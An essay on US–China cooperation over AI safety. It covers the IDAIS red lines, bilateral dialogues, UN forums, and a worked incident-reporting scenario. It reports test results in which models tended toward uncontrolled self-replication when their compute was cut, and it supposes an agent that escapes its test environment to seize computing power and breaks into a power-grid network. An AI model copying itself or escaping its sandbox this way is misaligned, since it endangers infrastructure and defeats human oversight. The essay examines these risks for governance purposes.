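National interest probably also affects this choice. If every developer slowed down equally, Chinese companies would stay behind for longer. With targeted limits, they could catch up until their own models became dangerous enough to restrict. Gao's position suits China, just as Amodei's suits Anthropic, but that doesn't make either position wrong. Gao could make his much stronger by describing a test that detects whether a system can rewrite its goals before it does so, and by saying who in China would have the power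 to stop that system.

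## Whether the two rivals can cooperate on AI safety

Gao Wen and Dario Amodei disagree about the pace of AI development, but both want limits on systems that could rewrite or improve themselves. Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on such a limit in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance".

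IDAIS is a Track 2 dialogue, meaning its participants are experts who don't represent their governments. Track 1 talks are between the governments themselves. The scientists have agreed on much more than the governments have, but their recommendations aren't binding.

### What the scientists asked for

The first IDAIS statement, from October 2023, was mainly about oversight. It called on governments to make developers register models above a certain capability level, to track incidents, and to require outside audits of the most advanced systems. It also called on developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a share that Yao and Xue later supported in *Science*.

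The Beijing statement of March 2024 added five red lines:

1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance.
2. No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
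4. No AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Zhang Peng, who would have to obey the red lines as chief executive of Zhipu, also signed.

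The lines are less strict than they sound. Under the first, a company could let AI design its next model as long as a person approved the work, so the line permits much of the self-improvement that Xue says has already begun. People could also disagree widely about the meaning of words such as "unduly" and "substantially".

Test results depend heavily on where the tester sets the threshold. Shanghai AI Lab found that no leading model crossed its own red lines, including those for self-replication. It then tested 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as when someone was reducing their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to AI Safety in China. An official enforcing the Beijing wording would have to decide which kind of result counts.

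Later IDAIS statements focused more on this problem. In September 2024, participants at a meeting in Venice asked governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies and to support research on verification, so that countries could check one another's claims. Yao, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang, a former chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the statement. In July 2025, participants at a Shanghai meeting called for red lines that could be verified worldwide and for developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

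It is hard to tell whether the Venice statement changed Chinese policy. As Zhang and colleagues recount, TC260 drafted an emergency guide for generative AI within three months of the statement, and the national emergency plan included AI soon afterwards. But China has had a unified emergency system since the early 2000s, and officials could have extended it to AI without prompting from scientists. The timing alone doesn't show that the statement had an influence, though some influence is plausible because Xue and other signatories also advise the government.

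### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese delegation objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They didn't meet for a second round under President Biden, although he and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons that November.

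Xi brought the subject up again when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, saying the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI. The American side didn't acknowledge discussing it. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI (Sheehan, 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*). They signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), published four days before Xi's visit to Washington began in September.

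That visit produced more, and by its end the two governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Trade negotiators had also discussed AI when they met in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would set up the dialogue within their existing trade talks, and that the first session had already taken place (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The next was due by the end of November.

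The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred word for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is harmless in a press release, but most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that don't exist yet. If negotiators write rules about "SI incidents", they will need to say that the rules cover today's models.

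Bessent gave some idea of the agenda in September, when he mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in command of them. He also said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working.

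Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

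Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so it is unclear what Xi accepted.

News reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation, but they don't describe the AI dialogue session that both governments had promised for November or report that the incident channel had opened. Trump's remark about guardrails was still a change from September, when he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But the two governments had produced no agreed text beyond the September announcements.

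### The United Nations and China's own organisation

Chinese officials say they want the United Nations, rather than two great powers, at the centre of AI governance. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry repeated this on the Monday after Xi's visit to Washington, but also called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway". In September 2025, Vice-Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that AI must stay under human control and that major powers should prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. He also supported two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance.

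At the same Security Council meeting, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, said that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to impose centralised control of AI.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and it was founded a year later. Xi promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit after Trump had gone home. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Ma presented the organisation as a complement to the UN's work.

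China has good reasons to prefer these forums. Developing countries are a majority in the UN General Assembly, and many of them want what China offers, such as cheap models, training and a say in the rules. Dawn reported that Xi was using the APEC summit to position China as an alternative to the United States. The new organisation may also benefit Chinese companies, since countries that learn to use AI with Chinese help are likely to use Chinese models. That would fit the strategy that Rogier Creemers described.

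There is also a fair argument for including every country. A country with no AI industry would still suffer if an uncontrolled system spread across the internet, and it has little reason to trust two rivals to protect it. But preventing such a disaster doesn't seem to be the main purpose of the meetings China hosts. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Beijing Review, 2026) emphasizes building AI capacity and calls for developing countries to benefit equally. Its first four recommendations concern innovation, adoption, open source and data.

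In talks about loss of control over AI, including the countries that build the most capable systems matters more than including many countries. The United States rejects centralised control by international bodies and hasn't joined China's organisation, so direct talks between the two countries are the more promising way to reduce the danger, at least for now. UN bodies could still help by giving both countries a neutral scientific account of the risks.

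### Three proposals

Some researchers would start with subjects on which the two countries already agree. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages. They found considerable overlap in concerns about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how they work. They also found agreement on involving many groups in governance and on using AI to improve safety.

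These would be easy subjects for a first meeting, partly because they are vague. Almost everyone supports transparency in principle, but agreement is harder when someone has to disclose something, and a Chinese regulator may want to see inside an algorithm for reasons that an American one would reject. Bessent's agenda of runaway agents and weapons is harder to discuss but more useful, and China's TC260 framework also covers both dangers.

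Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer to protect its own people, whatever the other country does. He doesn't expect binding agreements soon, but he thinks talks would help officials and experts learn better methods from one another and let each government find out what the other was actually doing about safety.

American researchers know more about testing AI models for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading a human operator. Sheehan argues that Chinese regulators have more experience of running a system in which companies register models, test them and follow detailed technical standards. He thinks the United States could learn from this system, though he doesn't want it to copy China's controls on speech.

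The main strength of Sheehan's approach is that neither government has to act against its own interests, but this also limits what it can achieve. Both countries have a selfish reason to stop their own models from helping terrorists, so they may need only information and encouragement to do it. Neither has such a reason to slow AI development alone, so parallel efforts won't be enough if safety turns out to require slowing down. Sheehan accepts that his approach might prove insufficient.

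Gong Ke, the adviser who compared AI to civil aviation at the Hong Kong forum in December, has a narrower proposal, an agreement on which AI incidents must be reported. This is the most immediately useful of the three ideas, because the two governments have promised a channel for incidents without publicly defining what an incident is. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the channel, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

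### One incident, step by step

The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in China or the United States, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking. OpenAI has already acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent late on a Saturday night. The agent escapes its test environment and starts looking for computing power. By Sunday afternoon in China, it has broken into the network of a company that runs part of a provincial power grid. The power is still on, but Chinese engineers can see that someone is inside the network and that the traffic comes from the United States.

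The company has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. TC260's emergency guide grades incidents by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. A break-in at a power company that caused no damage would score high on the first criterion and perhaps close to zero on the other two. The guide's example of the most serious level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. An American official would be unlikely to phone Beijing about that, and might not want Beijing to phone about it either. The two governments would therefore need a shared definition of a serious incident, which should include unauthorised access to critical infrastructure even if it causes no damage.

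The deadline is the next problem. Existing laws and codes set very different ones:

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| European Union's code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| European Union's code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

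Zhang and colleagues list these rules as models for reporting within a country. Even the shortest deadline could be too long here, because Chinese officials may want to respond to an apparent American attack within hours. The governments would also have to decide when the reporting period begins. If it begins when the company is certain its agent is responsible, the company could investigate for days before it had to tell anyone. It would be better for the period to begin at the first reasonable suspicion, and to let the company correct its report later.

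The company then tells an American official, who needs someone to call. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but neither a finance minister nor a trade negotiator can tell whether a person or a program has broken into a power grid. Each government needs a named office that is staffed overnight, has interpreters, and can quickly reach the engineers who defend networks. In China that might be CNCERT, the cybersecurity emergency team. Each government also needs to let its office speak without first getting approval from national leaders, which may be difficult in a system as centralised as China's.

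The message should help the Chinese engineers stop the agent. It could include the addresses the agent is using, what the agent seems to be looking for and when the company expects to shut it down. It doesn't need to explain how the model works.

Chinese officials would still have good reason to be suspicious, because a government caught hacking a power grid could claim that a runaway agent did it. They could check part of the message by seeing whether the intrusion comes from the listed addresses and stops when the Americans said it would. A match would make the explanation somewhat more believable, though a state that controlled the attack could also stop it on time. Logs from the company would help more, and the governments could agree beforehand which logs to keep and share.

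Finally, the officials need to know what happens to a country that reports an incident. Under the European code, reporting one isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Without a similar rule, the American government might say nothing for fear that Beijing would publish the message or demand compensation.

The case would be harder if the agent ran on a Chinese open model that a criminal in a third country had downloaded. No company would be in charge of the agent, and the Chinese government might not know it existed. Washington could still use the channel to ask a question, so the rules should cover requests for help as well as confessions.

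Gong's proposal wouldn't work if companies could hide incidents from their own governments. TC260 expects Chinese companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, but the three categories in its guide (harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks) don't include loss of control. Both countries would therefore need to make domestic changes before the proposal could do much to help them cooperate.

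### No way to check

The most common objection to cooperation is that neither country can verify what the other is doing. If Chinese officials say they test whether every advanced model could help someone develop biological weapons, the Americans can't inspect the laboratories to check.

Sheehan replies that the talks don't depend on trust, because their purpose is to learn whether the other side understands a risk. An official who has worked on testing can explain which tests failed and why, while one who has only memorised a slogan soon runs out of answers. The talks don't prove that either side will act, but they provide evidence about whether it will, especially when considered alongside each government's own interests.

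This is a good reply if the goals are as modest as Sheehan's. Better information could also slow a race driven mainly by each country's fear that the other is rushing, but it would do little to restrain a country that hoped to dominate the other permanently.

The reply doesn't work for a binding limit on training, because cheating could bring a large advantage and a country that understands a rule may still break it. Each country would probably need inspectors in the other's data centres or another reliable way to measure how the other used its chips. This is why the IDAIS scientists asked for research on verification. An incident channel requires much less verification, since a country that receives a warning can often check it against activity on its own networks.

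### Safety in exchange for chips

American critics also worry that China will offer promises about safety in return for looser export controls. Sheehan thinks the United States should refuse such a trade, and should walk away if Chinese officials want only to bargain. He argues that making AI safe takes continuous effort from people who want to solve the problem, and that a government that did it as a favour to a rival would do it badly.

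He is probably right about research and testing, which are easy to do carelessly. His argument is weaker for actions that others can observe. If China agreed to report incidents within six hours because it wanted something in return, the reports would be just as useful.

Many Chinese commentators suspect the opposite, that Americans use safety as an excuse for restricting chips. Keeping AI safety separate from chip restrictions would help with both suspicions, and the two governments have partly managed this so far. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still called for cooperation on AI risks, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a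 promise of more cooperation.

This separation is fragile because the governments have made the dialogue part of their trade talks, and the current trade truce expires in January 2027. China has also suspended useful contacts over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, it suspended the two militaries' meetings under a 1998 agreement on avoiding accidents at sea. The meetings resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

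An incident channel is most valuable when relations are bad, so the governments should separate it from the trade talks and agree to keep it open during disputes. This reasoning has some support in China. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, sharply criticises American AI policy, but she also warns that without effective crisis management, strategic misjudgments could turn into a confrontation neither country can control.

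### Teaching a rival too much

Trump raised a third objection in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, but that month Epoch AI estimated it at about four months.

In some fields, safety testing carries real risks. To test whether a model can help design a pathogen, researchers need questions that a successful designer would have to answer, and those questions could guide someone who wants to build a pathogen. Methods for getting a model to show its full hacking ability in a test can also improve that ability.

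Sheehan would judge each exchange by its effects. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States should want even an adversary to have it. Where the details are too sensitive to share, experts could discuss their general approach to testing, such as how often they test, who can stop a release and what result would lead them to stop it, without revealing the test questions.

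Safety and capability are harder to measure than his example implies, and the two sides may disagree about which techniques pass. But refusing to share anything is also risky. If Chinese developers are only months behind, they will soon have models with the dangerous abilities that American companies are now learning to test for. The United States would be safer if Chinese developers knew how to find those abilities before releasing the models for anyone to download.
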